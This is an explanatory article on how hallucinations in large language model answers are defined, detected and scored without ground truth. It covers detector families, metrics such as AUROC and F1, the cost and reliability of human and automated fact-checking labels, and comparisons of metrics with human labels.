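# Detecting AI hallucinations without ground truth: combining many weak estimates

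## What a hallucination is and how detectors are scored

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write by predicting one word, or piece of a word, after another. The result usually reads well whether or not it is true. A hallucination is content in an AI answer that is false or unsupported by the source the answer was meant to rely on. Examples include an invented precedent in a legal memo and a detail in a summary that is not in the original article.

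A hallucination detector is a method that scores an answer for the risk that it contains a hallucination. In *A Systematic Literature Review on Hallucination Detection Methods in LLMs*, Bestetti, Zhang and Stefanidis (2026) found 50 peer-reviewed studies from 2023 to 2025 that propose methods for open-domain questions alone. A typical detector gives a weak estimate, meaning a score that beats chance but has errors of unknown size. Ground truth, the label that careful checking against evidence would establish, is much harder to get. Whether combining weak estimates can make up for missing ground truth depends first on what each one estimates.

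### Factuality and faithfulness

According to *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022), the standard definition of hallucination is "generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". This definition dates from work on translation and summarization, where there is always a source. Once people began asking chatbots open questions without providing a source, the word came to cover false statements as well.

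Factuality is agreement with facts about the world. Faithfulness is agreement with a given source text, whether or not that text is true. A variation on one of Ji and colleagues' examples shows the difference. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. Suppose a news article misprints the year as 2021, and a user asks an LLM to summarize the article. A summary that repeats "2021" is faithful but not factual. If the summary gives 2019 instead, it is factual but contradicts the article.

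*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) measured how often the two diverge. For 500 BBC articles, three annotators each judged one-sentence summaries written by four systems and by the BBC's journalists. More than 70% of the summaries contained something the article did not support. Most of this was "extrinsic", meaning that the article neither stated nor contradicted it. Over 90% of the extrinsic material was wrong, but the rest was true. For example, one system correctly dated a London mayoral election to 2016, although the article never gave the year.

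*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the two criteria by comparing each claim in an answer with a reference answer. Under the faithfulness criterion, the answer is a hallucination if it contains at least one claim that the reference doesn't support. Under the factual criterion, it is a hallucination if at least one claim contradicts the reference, or is specific and untrue. Under both criteria, wrong answers and right answers with a false detail are hallucinations. The criteria give different labels to a right answer with a true detail that the reference leaves out, which is common when the reference is only a few words long.

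Sometimes people disagree about which standard applies at all. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, imagine a model that reads a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and then answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher might call that a hallucination; someone who works on open questions might not. Liu and colleagues propose that every label should come with a statement of which body of facts counts as true and which source wins in a conflict. This doesn't settle the Holmes case, but it does show that two studies can both report on "hallucination" while measuring different things. Of the 50 studies that Bestetti and colleagues reviewed, 37 target factuality, 12 target faithfulness and one targets both. (The review left out methods that need a source document, so the true share of faithfulness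 work is surely larger.)

### The unit that carries the label

A label can apply to a whole answer, a sentence, a marked stretch of text or a single claim, and the choice affects how hallucinations are counted. In another example from Liu and colleagues, an article reports that a company's revenue of $2.1 billion missed analysts' expectations, and a model writes that the company "exceeded analyst expectations with Q3 revenue of $2.1 billion". This is one hallucination out of one if each sentence gets a label, but one out of two if each claim does, because the revenue figure is right.

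Claims are the most informative unit, but the score depends on where someone decides one claim ends and the next begins. Marked stretches of text have a similar boundary problem. In an illustration from *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), the same detector output scores from 0.27 to 1.00 depending on whether annotators marked characters, words, names or sentences. Averaging sentence scores gives a score for the whole answer, but that score doesn't show which sentence is at fault.

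### Families of detector

Some detectors compare the answer with a text that the user supplies. The oldest of these count shared words. ROUGE, the best known, needs a reference answer and counts the words and word sequences that the answer shares with it, so it measures similarity of wording. The wrong answer "Brad Pitt was born in 1961" shares five of its six words with the correct "Brad Pitt was born in 1963".

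Entailment models, trained for natural language inference (NLI), take two texts and estimate whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. When the first text is the source and the second is the answer, the model estimates whether the source supports the answer. Maynez and colleagues found that entailment scores tracked human judgments of faithfulness better than ROUGE did. If the source is wrong, an answer that repeats its error can still score as supported.

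Question-answering checks, such as the early *FEQA* (2020), also need the source. One model turns the answer into questions, a second model answers them from the source text, and the score reflects how well the second model's replies match the original answer. This again measures faithfulness, and mistakes by either model directly affect the score.

Where there is no source, a detector can look at how the model behaves when asked again. Agreement among repeated samples needs only the ability to put the same question many times. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, reasoned that a model with solid information on a topic will repeat the same facts, while invented facts will vary from one sample to the next. Their method takes one main answer and N further samples (N = 20 in the experiments) and scores each sentence r of the main answer by its conflict with the samples S₁ to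 S_N. In the version that uses an entailment model, the score is the average probability of contradiction:

score(r) = (1/N) × Σ P(S_n contradicts r)

Four other versions replace the entailment model with a measure of sentence similarity, a question-answering check, a measure of how rare each word is among the samples, or a prompt that asks an LLM whether the sample supports the sentence. Manakul and colleagues tested them on 238 short biographies by GPT-3, an OpenAI model now several generations old, after labelling all 1,908 sentences by hand. The prompt version did best, and its scores for whole passages had a correlation of 0.78 with the human scores.

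Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, start from the same idea and work at the level of meaning. Their method samples ten answers and uses an entailment check to group them: two answers share a group if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" land together. It then computes the entropy, a standard measure of spread, over the groups c:

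SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

In the simplest variant, P(c) is the share of samples that fall in group c. One example from Farquhar and colleagues is a question about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, to which a model sometimes gives the correct protein variant and sometimes a wrong one. If all ten samples agreed, the entropy would be 0. If six gave one variant and four the other, it would be −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4), or about 0.67. Both methods measure how consistent the answers are, so a model that has learned a common misconception will repeat it in all ten samples and score as perfectly safe. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method does not catch such errors.

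Another kind of detector uses the token probabilities of a single answer. A token is a word or piece of a word, and the model assigns a probability to each one it writes. The detector averages −log p over a sentence, or takes the highest value in it, so improbable words raise the score. In an example from Manakul and colleagues, "footballer" gets a high probability after "Lionel Messi is a", but after "John Smith is a" the probability is spread over many professions. Commercial services often withhold these probabilities, and a low one can reflect uncertainty about the phrasing as well as the fact. On the GPT-3 biographies, the method's best correlation with the human scores was 0.58. Using probabilities from a different model, LLaMA, reduced the best correlation to 0.36.

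Some detectors use a model's internal states, the numerical activations it computes while processing the text. These detectors are usually small classifiers trained on the activations to separate true answers from false ones. They require an open model and, in most versions, labelled examples. The classifier measures how closely an answer resembles the errors in those examples, so it may not work on new kinds of question.

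An LLM judge is a second language model prompted to rate or classify the answer, with or without access to evidence. Bestetti and colleagues found it to be the most common technique, used in 17 of their 50 studies, presumably because it needs only text. Its verdict depends on what the judging model has learned, so a judge with the same gaps in knowledge as the model under test may accept its false answers.

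Finally, a detector can check the answer against search results or a database such as Wikidata. The usual procedure splits the answer into claims, retrieves evidence for each one, and has an entailment model or LLM judge compare the two. This is the closest method to human fact-checking, but it only measures agreement with the evidence it retrieves, and it works poorly on obscure or very recent topics. Evidence helps when it is available. When Manakul and colleagues replaced the repeated samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article, the correlation of their prompt version rose from 0.78 to 0.86.

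These weaknesses differ between detector families, and Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, give that as a reason to combine the families.

### Precision, recall, F1 and AUROC

Suppose a detector has scored six answers for risk, and a careful check has established which of them are hallucinated.

| Answer | Risk score | Ground truth |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | hallucinated |
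| B | 0.8 | correct |
| C | 0.6 | correct |
| D | 0.4 | hallucinated |
| E | 0.3 | correct |
| F | 0.1 | correct |

To turn scores into decisions, someone has to pick a threshold. At 0.5, the detector flags A, B and C. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are hallucinated, here 1 of 3, or 0.33. Recall is the share of hallucinated answers that the detector flags, here 1 of 2, or 0.50. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.40. Lowering the threshold to 0.35, without changing the detector, flags D as well and raises precision to 0.50, recall to 1.00 and F1 to 0.67.

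AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't require a threshold. It is the probability that the detector gives a random hallucinated answer a higher risk score than a random correct one. In the example, the two hallucinated answers, A and D, and the four correct ones form eight pairs. A scores above all four correct answers, while D scores above E and F but below B and C. The detector therefore ranks 6 of the 8 pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.75. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random ranking averages 0.5.

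Semantic entropy reached an average AUROC of 0.790 across 30 model and task combinations, against 0.698 for the best rival method that Farquhar and colleagues tried and 0.687 for a classifier on the model's internal states. So when a correct answer was paired with a wrong one, semantic entropy gave the correct answer the higher risk score roughly one time in five. Results can be far worse on other data. *PARALLAX* (2026) compared 22 detection methods on RAGTruth, a collection of answers that models wrote from supplied documents, and all 22 scored between 0.43 and 0.57, with none significantly better than chance.

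A good AUROC can also hide poor precision when hallucinations are rare. For *HalluPeer* (2026), two experts read 1,161 real peer reviews from a machine-learning conference and found 20 hallucinations, about 1.7%. A detector that caught 18 of those 20 and wrongly flagged a tenth of the sound reviews would have an AUROC of 0.90, but it would also raise about 114 false alarms, so only 14% of its flags would be right. In the GPT-3 biographies, errors are common. 73% of the sentences contain one, so a detector that flagged every sentence would have a precision of 0.73 without distinguishing correct sentences from incorrect ones. Precision and F1 figures from two datasets are hard to compare unless the share of hallucinations is similar in both.

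### Three tasks that need ground truth

The most familiar task is to flag individual answers that a person should check before they are sent. Someone has to set the threshold for flagging, and without ground-truth labels they cannot know how many false alarms or misses a given threshold will produce.

Ranking detectors is a separate task, and the fair way to do it is to run them all on the same set of answers with ground-truth labels. *OpenHalDet* (2026) uses shared responses and a shared scoring rule, but its labels come from comparison with reference answers, and it warns against treating them as human-certified judgments of factuality. Small label errors that affect all detectors alike might not change the ranking, but errors that favour one method will.

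A separate task is to estimate how often a system hallucinates, which takes one number for the whole system rather than a verdict on each answer. Counting a detector's flags does not reliably give this rate. In the toy set, the true rate is 2 in 6, or 33%, but the detector flags 50% of the answers at the first threshold and 67% at the second, even though the second is better by precision, recall and F1. A detector can also get the rate exactly right while being wrong about ten answers, if it misses five hallucinations and raises five false alarms.

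In all three tasks, people use a detector because they don't have true labels for their answers, but they need true labels to find out whether the detector works. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) calls human-verified labels the gold standard but notes that they are slow and costly to get, especially for answers based on long documents. An LLM judge or another detector can supply labels more cheaply, but those labels contain errors, which tend to be systematic. If the labels are wrong on the same answers that the detector being tested gets wrong, the two will agree, and the detector will look better than it is.

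## What it costs to find out whether an answer is true

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether they need ID to vote in the UK, and it replies: "Yes, you need photo ID to vote in the UK. The rule started in 2023, and research shows that it has hit turnout hard. If you have no ID, you can apply for a free certificate." Local Government Lawyer reported in *Thinktank urges Government to close regulatory gap on “unreliable” AI services* that the think tank Demos asked five AI services about elections and found factual errors, some of them about voter ID, in 34.1% of the answers.

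To give the reply a ground-truth label, a checker has to split it into claims, find evidence on each one, decide whether the evidence supports the claim, and settle any disagreement with other checkers. Each step causes trouble even though the reply is only three sentences long.

### Where checking goes wrong

The reply contains at least four claims: voters need photo ID, the rule started in 2023, research shows a large fall in turnout, and a free certificate is available. The turnout claim is too vague to check. It cites no study, and "hard" could mean a drop of one percentage point or ten. One checker might accept the claim because some study found a drop, while another might reject it because the drop was small.

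Splitting an answer into claims can also remove context. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a test of hallucination in conversations, checks most answers claim by claim but judges answers that contain computer code as a whole. A chatbot may define a function early in its answer and use it later, and a checker who sees only the later line will think the function is invented. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) keeps sentences whole because splitting them also introduces errors. It fails a sentence if any part of it is wrong or uncertain. Under that rule, the second sentence of the voting reply fails if the turnout claim does, even if the checker accepts the date.

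Evidence about the certificate is quick to find because a government website describes it. The turnout claim might depend on a paper behind a paywall, or on a table deep inside a PDF that a search tool cannot open. Even a source that the checker can read may be unreliable or unrepresentative. Huang and colleagues, who study deep research reports (long syntheses that AI agents write after searching the literature), point out that a cited paper may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked, so a claim can be faithful to its citation without being factual. A report may contain hundreds of such claims, and checking just one against the wider literature can take hours.

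The claim that voters need photo ID is harder to check than it looks, because its truth depends on the place and the election. In May 2026, voters in English local elections had to show photo ID at the polling station, but voters in elections for the Scottish Parliament and the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, did not. The date also depends on the place; 2023 is right for England, but Northern Ireland has required photo ID since 2003.

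Checkers need a rule for whether an incomplete answer counts as false, and the rule changes the results. GOV.UK Chat, the British government's AI assistant, answers from official guidance, and its assessors call an answer accurate only if it meets all the standards of that guidance. According to *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026), accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest tests to 90%, and answers that fail often cover only some parts of the user's question. If the assessors gave credit for partial answers, the figure would be higher.

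When two checkers disagree, the usual remedy is to add a third or have the two discuss it, which at least doubles the cost of the label. In specialist subjects, a second qualified person may not exist. Huang and colleagues found that checking can be much harder for experts even slightly outside their own field, and they considered it unrealistic to have several experts judge every claim.

### Checking by hand

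In October 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact published *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, which shows what hand-checking involves when the right answer keeps changing. Its fact checkers and data scientists asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. For the first report, they annotated by hand the repeated answers to 22 questions, which ranged from simple factual queries to contested civic topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

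The team used five criteria. Factuality means that the claims are accurate and represent the evidence correctly. Transparency covers good sources, admitted limitations and a clear line between fact and opinion. Timeliness requires current information and a chatbot that recognises when its knowledge may be stale. Consistency means giving materially the same answer over time and when the question is reworded. Civic responsibility covers balance on democratically important questions and whether the chatbot repeats misinformation. Only some of this concerns hallucination, since an answer can be true in every detail and still do badly on transparency because it cites nothing.

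Asking a chatbot questions every day tests its timeliness and consistency, since a single answer can't show whether the chatbot will answer differently tomorrow. It also adds work, because a team that asks 22 questions a day for ten weeks collects 1,540 answers from each chatbot.

The chatbots answered many of the questions accurately, and none repeated the central piece of misinformation behind the more sensitive ones. But some presented old information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure. Checkers face the same problem, because when a benefit rate changes, the answer key becomes wrong unless someone updates it and records the date from which each version applies.

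Several chatbots also presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere, although its four nations set many of their own. In the voting example, a checker thinking of a general election could mark "yes, you need photo ID" as correct, while one thinking of Cardiff in May 2026 could mark it as wrong. A usable label therefore has to specify the date and place as well as the claim.

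Twenty-two questions are enough to reveal these kinds of failure but too few to estimate how often chatbots are wrong in general. They do allow detail that is hard to match in larger studies. Full Fact published the questions, its own reference answers and the analysis, so an outsider can dispute a particular label. The charity's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* reports that an earlier trial found dozens of major errors when chatbots assessed false claims.

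Broader coverage takes a much larger organisation, and few people who want to test a detector have access to one. For the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), professional journalists from 22 public media organisations in 18 countries assessed answers about the news in 14 languages.

Labeling time varies with the material. Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students label a little over 120 claims from ten answers about research papers. The students needed around ten hours, or roughly five minutes per claim, because they had to understand the papers first. Huang and colleagues spent more than 400 hours of expert time on 944 claims from deep research reports, or at least 25 minutes per claim, including several rounds of review.

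### Checking claims by machine

In 2023, Sewon Min and colleagues introduced FActScore, which splits a long text into "atomic" facts, each a single short statement, and calculates the share that a trusted source supports. They tested it on biographies, with Wikipedia as the source. FActScore helped make claim-by-claim checking the standard way to score long answers, but it only works for subjects that its source covers.

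SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, removed that limit in 2024 by replacing the fixed source with Google. As Fan and colleagues describe it, a language model first extracts claims that make sense on their own. For each claim, it writes a search query, reads the results and writes the next query based on them. After five searches, it labels the claim as supported or unsupported by the results. SAFE uses only snippets, the few lines of text that a search engine shows under each link. If the evidence is in a footnote or a table, SAFE may call a true claim unsupported. An ambiguous snippet can also lead it to accept a false claim.

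That matters little for facts in an encyclopedia but a lot for the questions in HalluHard, which Fan and colleagues designed to be hard for current models. HalluHard has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. After each answer, a second language model plays the user and writes a follow-up question, so every conversation has three turns. The model under test must cite a source for each factual claim.

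For each claim, an LLM judge starts from the citation and runs up to five rounds of search, stopping early if it has enough evidence. It can open web pages and PDFs, and it keeps the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words. It then decides whether the cited source exists with the right details and whether the source contains what the model attributed to it. If the judge cannot decide, another model with web search takes over. A claim counts as hallucinated if it fails either check.

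In one of Fan and colleagues' examples, a model correctly cited a real paper on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, but wrote that the questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge". The claim was false because SimpleQA's questions had to have answers that should not change over time. Anyone who checked only the paper's title would have missed the error, so the full text matters.

On the 120 or so claims the students labelled, the HalluHard judge agreed with their consensus 97.0% of the time about whether the reference was right and 87.9% of the time about its content. SAFE agreed 94.0% and 81.8% of the time. The six-point gap on content is about seven claims, all from one subject area, so it is modest evidence that reading the full text helps. The judge cost about a third as much as an OpenAI model with its own web search and took about as long.

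Without web search, Claude Opus 4.5 had an average hallucination rate of 60.0% across the four subjects, and GPT-5.2 in its "thinking" mode had 53.8%. With search, the rates fell to 30.2% and 38.2%. (Both models now have successors.) These rates count a true statement with the wrong citation as hallucinated, so they don't measure how much of the models' output was false. The averages also combine different units, because the coding rate is the share of answers with at least one invented package, function or installation command, while the other three rates are shares of claims.

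The rate is more informative when broken down by type of failure. On research questions, search reduced the share of Opus's claims with a bad reference from 38.6% to 7.0%, but 29.5% still misdescribed the source. For GPT-5.2, 6.4% had a bad reference and 51.6% misdescribed the source. Fan and colleagues think the models may differ because they chose different sources. Opus cited more encyclopedias, while GPT-5.2 cited more research papers, many of which are PDFs that the models could not open from a link. If so, part of Opus's advantage is that it picked sources that are easier to describe correctly.

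In the three subjects with citations, hallucination rates rose as the follow-up questions went on, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer reappeared in later ones. In coding, the rates fell. Coding conversations tend to start with a broad request and narrow to a specific bug, which gives the model fewer chances to make things up.

The measured hallucination rate depends heavily on the choice of questions. On LongFact, the older question set that came with SAFE, GPT-5 models had a hallucination rate of around 1% without browsing. On HalluHard, the rate for GPT-5 without search was 71.8%. The two tests differ in their subjects, rules and checker, so neither figure is GPT-5's true hallucination rate.

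Checking a test of this size by hand would be impractical. Fan and colleagues sampled up to 1,500 claims per model in each of the three subjects with citations, or up to 4,500 per model. At the students' pace of five minutes a claim, one person would need 375 hours to check 4,500 claims. The main comparison has 17 model configurations, so checking them all at that rate would take more than three years of full-time work, not counting the coding answers.

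Automated checkers are cheaper, but the cheapest ones do badly on hard material. Huang and colleagues tested several, all running on GPT-4.1, on 621 claims from deep research reports. These included GPT-Researcher and SmolAgents, two general research agents they adapted for checking, and their own system, DeepFact-Eval, which searches for relevant documents and then queries each one for details.

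| Checker | Accuracy | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 55.9% | negligible |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | $0.18 |
| SmolAgents | 68.8% | $0.62 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval, one claim at a time | 83.4% | $1.16 |

About 59% of the claims are supported, so a checker that approved every claim would have scored higher than SAFE. SAFE accepted only 40.6% of the supported claims because, as Fan and colleagues explain, it tends to reject a claim when its snippets don't contain the evidence. GPT-Researcher accepted 98.9% of the supported claims, but also most of the unsupported ones, because it counted a source on the right topic as support.

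At $1.16 a claim, checking 4,500 claims would cost about $5,200. A well-funded laboratory can afford that for one model, but few people would pay it every day to monitor a chatbot. Checking claims in groups reduces the cost to about $950 but lowers accuracy by seven points. DeepFact-Eval's lead over SAFE may also be inflated, because experts arrived at the labels partly by reviewing DeepFact-Eval's verdicts, but not SAFE's. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that labels revised in this way can drift towards the reasoning style of the checkers used to revise them.

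### Questions with one short answer

All this expense comes from letting the model write freely. A test can avoid most of it by asking only questions with a known short answer, such as a name or a date. Someone still has to establish each answer once, but from then on, the same key serves every model. (Matching free wording against a key brings its own errors, especially with rules that count shared words.)

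Even these answer keys contain mistakes, which matter more as models improve. SimpleQA's makers estimate its error rate at about 3%. GPT-5 in its thinking mode reached 95.1% with web search, leaving 4.9% of the questions marked wrong. Mistakes in the key could account for more than half of those, so at this level the test can hardly distinguish a better model from a worse one.

AA-Omniscience, a test by the firm Artificial Analysis, also uses questions with short known answers, and it lets the model decline to answer. The firm reports a "hallucination rate", which it defines in an unusual way:

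hallucination rate = wrong answers / all questions not answered correctly

If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines the other 20, its hallucination rate is 50%, because it gives wrong answers to 20 of the 40 questions it doesn't answer correctly. Yet it gets only 20% of all the questions wrong, and 25% of the 80 it attempts.

The rate therefore measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't have the right answer, and it can move in the opposite direction from the number of errors. A model with 90 right answers, 9 wrong and 1 declined has a rate of 90%. One with 10 right, 9 wrong and 81 declined has a rate of 10%, although both gave nine false answers. The share of attempted answers that are wrong is a better measure of the chance that a given answer is false.

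A model's willingness to decline also depends on the kind of question. Fan and colleagues wrote 350 short questions, some about obscure but real artworks and papers and others about invented ones. Models declined more often when the item did not exist and tended to guess when it was real but little known. Fan and colleagues suspect that models have seen traces of the real items, so a guess has some chance of being right. A test with many invented items would make the same model look more honest than a test about obscure real ones.

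Short questions cannot show how a model behaves in a long answer. In the SimpleQA example from HalluHard, the model gave a plausible but wrong summary of a real paper. A question with a one-word answer would not have exposed that error.

### How far to trust the labels

So far, human labels have been the standard for judging everything else right or wrong. The simplest way to check their reliability is to have two people label the same material and compare the results.

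Raw agreement is misleading here, because two people who label at random will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for that. If p_o is the share of items on which they agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance given how often each uses each label, then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

*HalluGen* (Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues, 2025) studied software that sharpens low-quality images, including brain scans, and sometimes adds structures that aren't there. Two experts marked the hallucinated regions in 50 images, patch by patch. Their agreement was measured with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. It was 0.30, half of the 0.60 that Kim and colleagues treat as the accepted minimum.

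To see how low a kappa of 0.30 is, suppose the images contain 1,000 patches and each of the two experts marks 200 of them. By chance, they would agree on 68% of the patches, mostly ones that neither marked. A kappa of 0.30 means that they agree on about 78%, but one expert marks only 88 of the 200 patches that the other marks.

Marking regions in a scan is harder than judging a sentence, so 0.30 doesn't estimate agreement on text. Fan and colleagues' two students agreed on 92.5% of their decisions about content, but correcting for chance still makes a difference. If 80% of the claims fail, a plausible figure for research questions without web search, chance agreement is again 68%. Kappa would then be about 0.77 for the students' 92.5%, 0.62 for the HalluHard judge's 87.9%, and 0.43 for SAFE's 81.8%.

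Agreement also doesn't show that labels are correct, because two people can make the same mistake. Checking correctness requires knowing the answer in advance, and the most practical way to do that is to plant the errors. Kim and colleagues built a generator that inserts hallucinations of a chosen type and size at known places in images, and used it to make a dataset of 4,350 images. When two experts saw its outputs mixed with ordinary reconstructions, they identified them correctly 50.5% of the time, no better than chance.

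Huang and colleagues did the same for text. They recruited PhD-level specialists, each with at least one first-author, peer-reviewed paper in the relevant field. Each specialist proposed six research questions, AI systems wrote a report on each one, and the specialist picked the three they felt most confident about. The researchers hid some claims with known answers among those to be checked. Most of these were real sentences with a planted error, such as a misattributed citation, a reversed cause and effect or a finding stretched too far. The specialists knew there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them, but they labelled only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly.

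This figure needs care because 120 of the 143 hidden claims in the test set contained planted errors, so someone who rejected everything would have scored 84%. The specialists got 56 claims wrong. Only 23 claims were sound, so at least 33 of those mistakes were on planted errors. Far fewer claims are bad in ordinary material, judging by the test claims without a planted error, of which 27% were unsupported. The specialists would probably score better on that mix if their main fault is accepting plausible sentences, but that is the fault that matters in a hallucination label.

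The specialists were much more accurate when they had an AI checker's evidence to consider. Huang and colleagues ran a checker on the same claims in three further rounds, using a stronger one each time. Where the checker's verdict differed from the current label, a specialist compared its evidence with the existing reasoning and decided whether to change the label. Accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%.

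The extra rounds also took less expert time than the original labelling. The first pass covered all 621 test claims and took 65.5% of the experts' time. In the later rounds, the number of claims that needed attention fell to 361, 247 and 182, and the last round took under 6% of the time. Reviewing a random three-quarters of the disagreements in each round would have been nearly as good, with a final accuracy of 89.5%. Anyone with a small budget for labels would probably gain more from having experts review disputed claims than from having them check every claim a second time.

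Established datasets have similar problems. Huang and colleagues ran DeepFact-Eval on SciFact, a collection of scientific claims, and Factcheck-Bench, a collection of claims from LLM answers. It matched the existing labels 84.6% and 82.0% of the time. They then reviewed the disagreements. For SciFact, they compared the cases with the evidence in the dataset. For Factcheck-Bench, they had people relabel the cases without knowing which label came from the dataset and which from DeepFact-Eval. Many of the apparent errors came from ambiguous claims or from labels that did not fit the evidence. After the review, DeepFact-Eval's estimated accuracy rose to 94.7% on SciFact and 93.0% on Factcheck-Bench, so roughly three-fifths to two-thirds of its apparent errors were arguably not errors.

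A review of this kind can only raise the score, because it skips cases where the checker and the label agree, even though both could be wrong. In the first round of review, the specialist and the AI checker were both wrong on 16 of the 143 hidden claims in the deep research reports (11.2%), and the review corrected none of them.

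## Hallucination metrics compared with human labels

Human labels are the best available test of an automatic detector, though they contain mistakes. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared six kinds of detector, or metrics, across four datasets, 37 language models and five decoding methods (rules for choosing each next word from a model's probabilities). Most of the detectors agreed poorly with the labels and with one another, and some of the better scores came from flagging almost every answer.

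### Detectors and datasets

The simplest detectors in the comparison are word-overlap measures such as ROUGE. BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words, so "car" and "automobile" count as similar. Its variant K-BERTScore compares the answer with the source. UniEval is a set of trained evaluators, one of which rates factual consistency. Q² is a question-answering check similar to FEQA, and Critic is an entailment-style classifier trained on dialogue. The comparison also includes an LLM judge, which reads the source and the answer and picks one of five descriptions of how they relate.

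Only one of the four datasets, Begin, has labels that clearly come from people. It contains replies that four older models, including GPT-2, wrote in conversations about a supplied passage. The conversations come from CMU-DoG, Topical-Chat and Wizard of Wikipedia. Annotators marked each reply as faithful, unfaithful or generic, and Kulkarni and colleagues left out the generic ones. HaluEval pairs correct answers with false ones that ChatGPT generated, so its labels record where each answer came from. Kulkarni and colleagues describe the labels in both Begin and HaluEval as human annotations.

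The 37 models generated new answers for the other two datasets, TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and FaithDial (more dialogue). Nobody labelled those answers, so they can be used to see how detector scores vary from model to model, but only Begin and HaluEval can be used to check whether the scores are right.

### Agreement with the labels

| Detector | Measure | Begin: CMU-DoG | Begin: Topical-Chat | Begin: Wizard | HaluEval: dialogue | HaluEval: questions | Average |
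|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | weighted F1 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Ensemble | PR-AUC | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.42 | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| Q² | PR-AUC | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Critic | weighted F1 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| K-BERTScore | PR-AUC | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| UniEval consistency | PR-AUC | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.50 |

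Kulkarni and colleagues put chance at 0.50 for PR-AUC and between 0.50 and 0.56 for weighted F1. The LLM judge is the only detector that scores clearly above chance on all five sets. The judge was gpt-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper model than the GPT-4 they name, so the table gives little evidence about the best judges, even those available at the time.

Critic scores 0.74 to 0.83 on Begin but about chance on HaluEval, probably because of its training data. Critic comes from the project that produced FaithDial, a dataset of corrected Wizard of Wikipedia conversations, and it scores highest on the Wizard part of Begin.

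The averages are hard to compare because they mix two measures, weighted F1 and PR-AUC (the area under the precision-recall curve). A PR-AUC of 0.72 can't be read as two points worse than an F1 of 0.74. Weighted F1 requires yes-or-no verdicts and averages the F1 scores for hallucinated and sound answers, weighted by the number of answers in each group. PR-AUC needs no threshold and summarises precision across all levels of recall.

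An appendix gives weighted F1 for all six. The judge still scores 0.74 and the ensemble 0.73, but Q² falls from third place to fifth, with 0.57. On the Wizard set, the ensemble's score drops from 0.96 to 0.85, only two points above Critic.

### High scores from flagging everything

About 83% of the labelled replies in the CMU-DoG set are hallucinated. If p is the share of hallucinated answers, a rule that flags everything has a precision of p and a recall of 1 on those answers, and an F1 of zero on the sound ones. Its weighted F1 is therefore

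p × 2p / (1 + p)

For p = 0.83, this is 0.75. UniEval, K-BERTScore and the ensemble also scored 0.75 on this set, and UniEval and the ensemble each flagged 2,949 of the 2,950 replies. A coin flip would score about 0.56, so using it as the baseline would make all three appear to detect hallucinations.

On Topical-Chat, flagging every reply scores 0.74, and none of the six scored higher. The same three detectors got 0.74, as did Critic, which flagged 97% of the replies. The judge got 0.71.

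Kulkarni and colleagues take this as a sign that the detectors have a limited grasp of hallucination, but the threshold rule probably contributed too. For detectors with continuous scores, they chose the threshold that gave the highest weighted F1 on the labelled data. When a score carries little information and five in six answers are bad, the best threshold by this rule flags every answer. On the HaluEval questions, where half the answers are false, K-BERTScore flagged 51% of all answers and reached an F1 of 0.76.

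### Same accuracy, different flags

Kulkarni and colleagues found weak or no correlation between most pairs of detectors, whereas noisy measurements of the same thing would rise and fall together. On Begin, UniEval's consistency score had a moderate negative correlation with the LLM judge. K-BERTScore and Q² had a mild positive correlation on every dataset. UniEval and K-BERTScore were right on the same answers more than 80% of the time on CMU-DoG and Topical-Chat, but only because both flagged nearly every answer.

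The choice of detector affects conclusions about the models. On TruthfulQA, Critic showed a statistically significant effect of model size (p < 0.001) and K-BERTScore did not (p = 0.12). On FaithDial, K-BERTScore showed a significant effect (p < 0.001) and Critic did not (p = 0.29). A researcher using only one of these detectors could have found a significant effect or not, depending on which dataset they chose.

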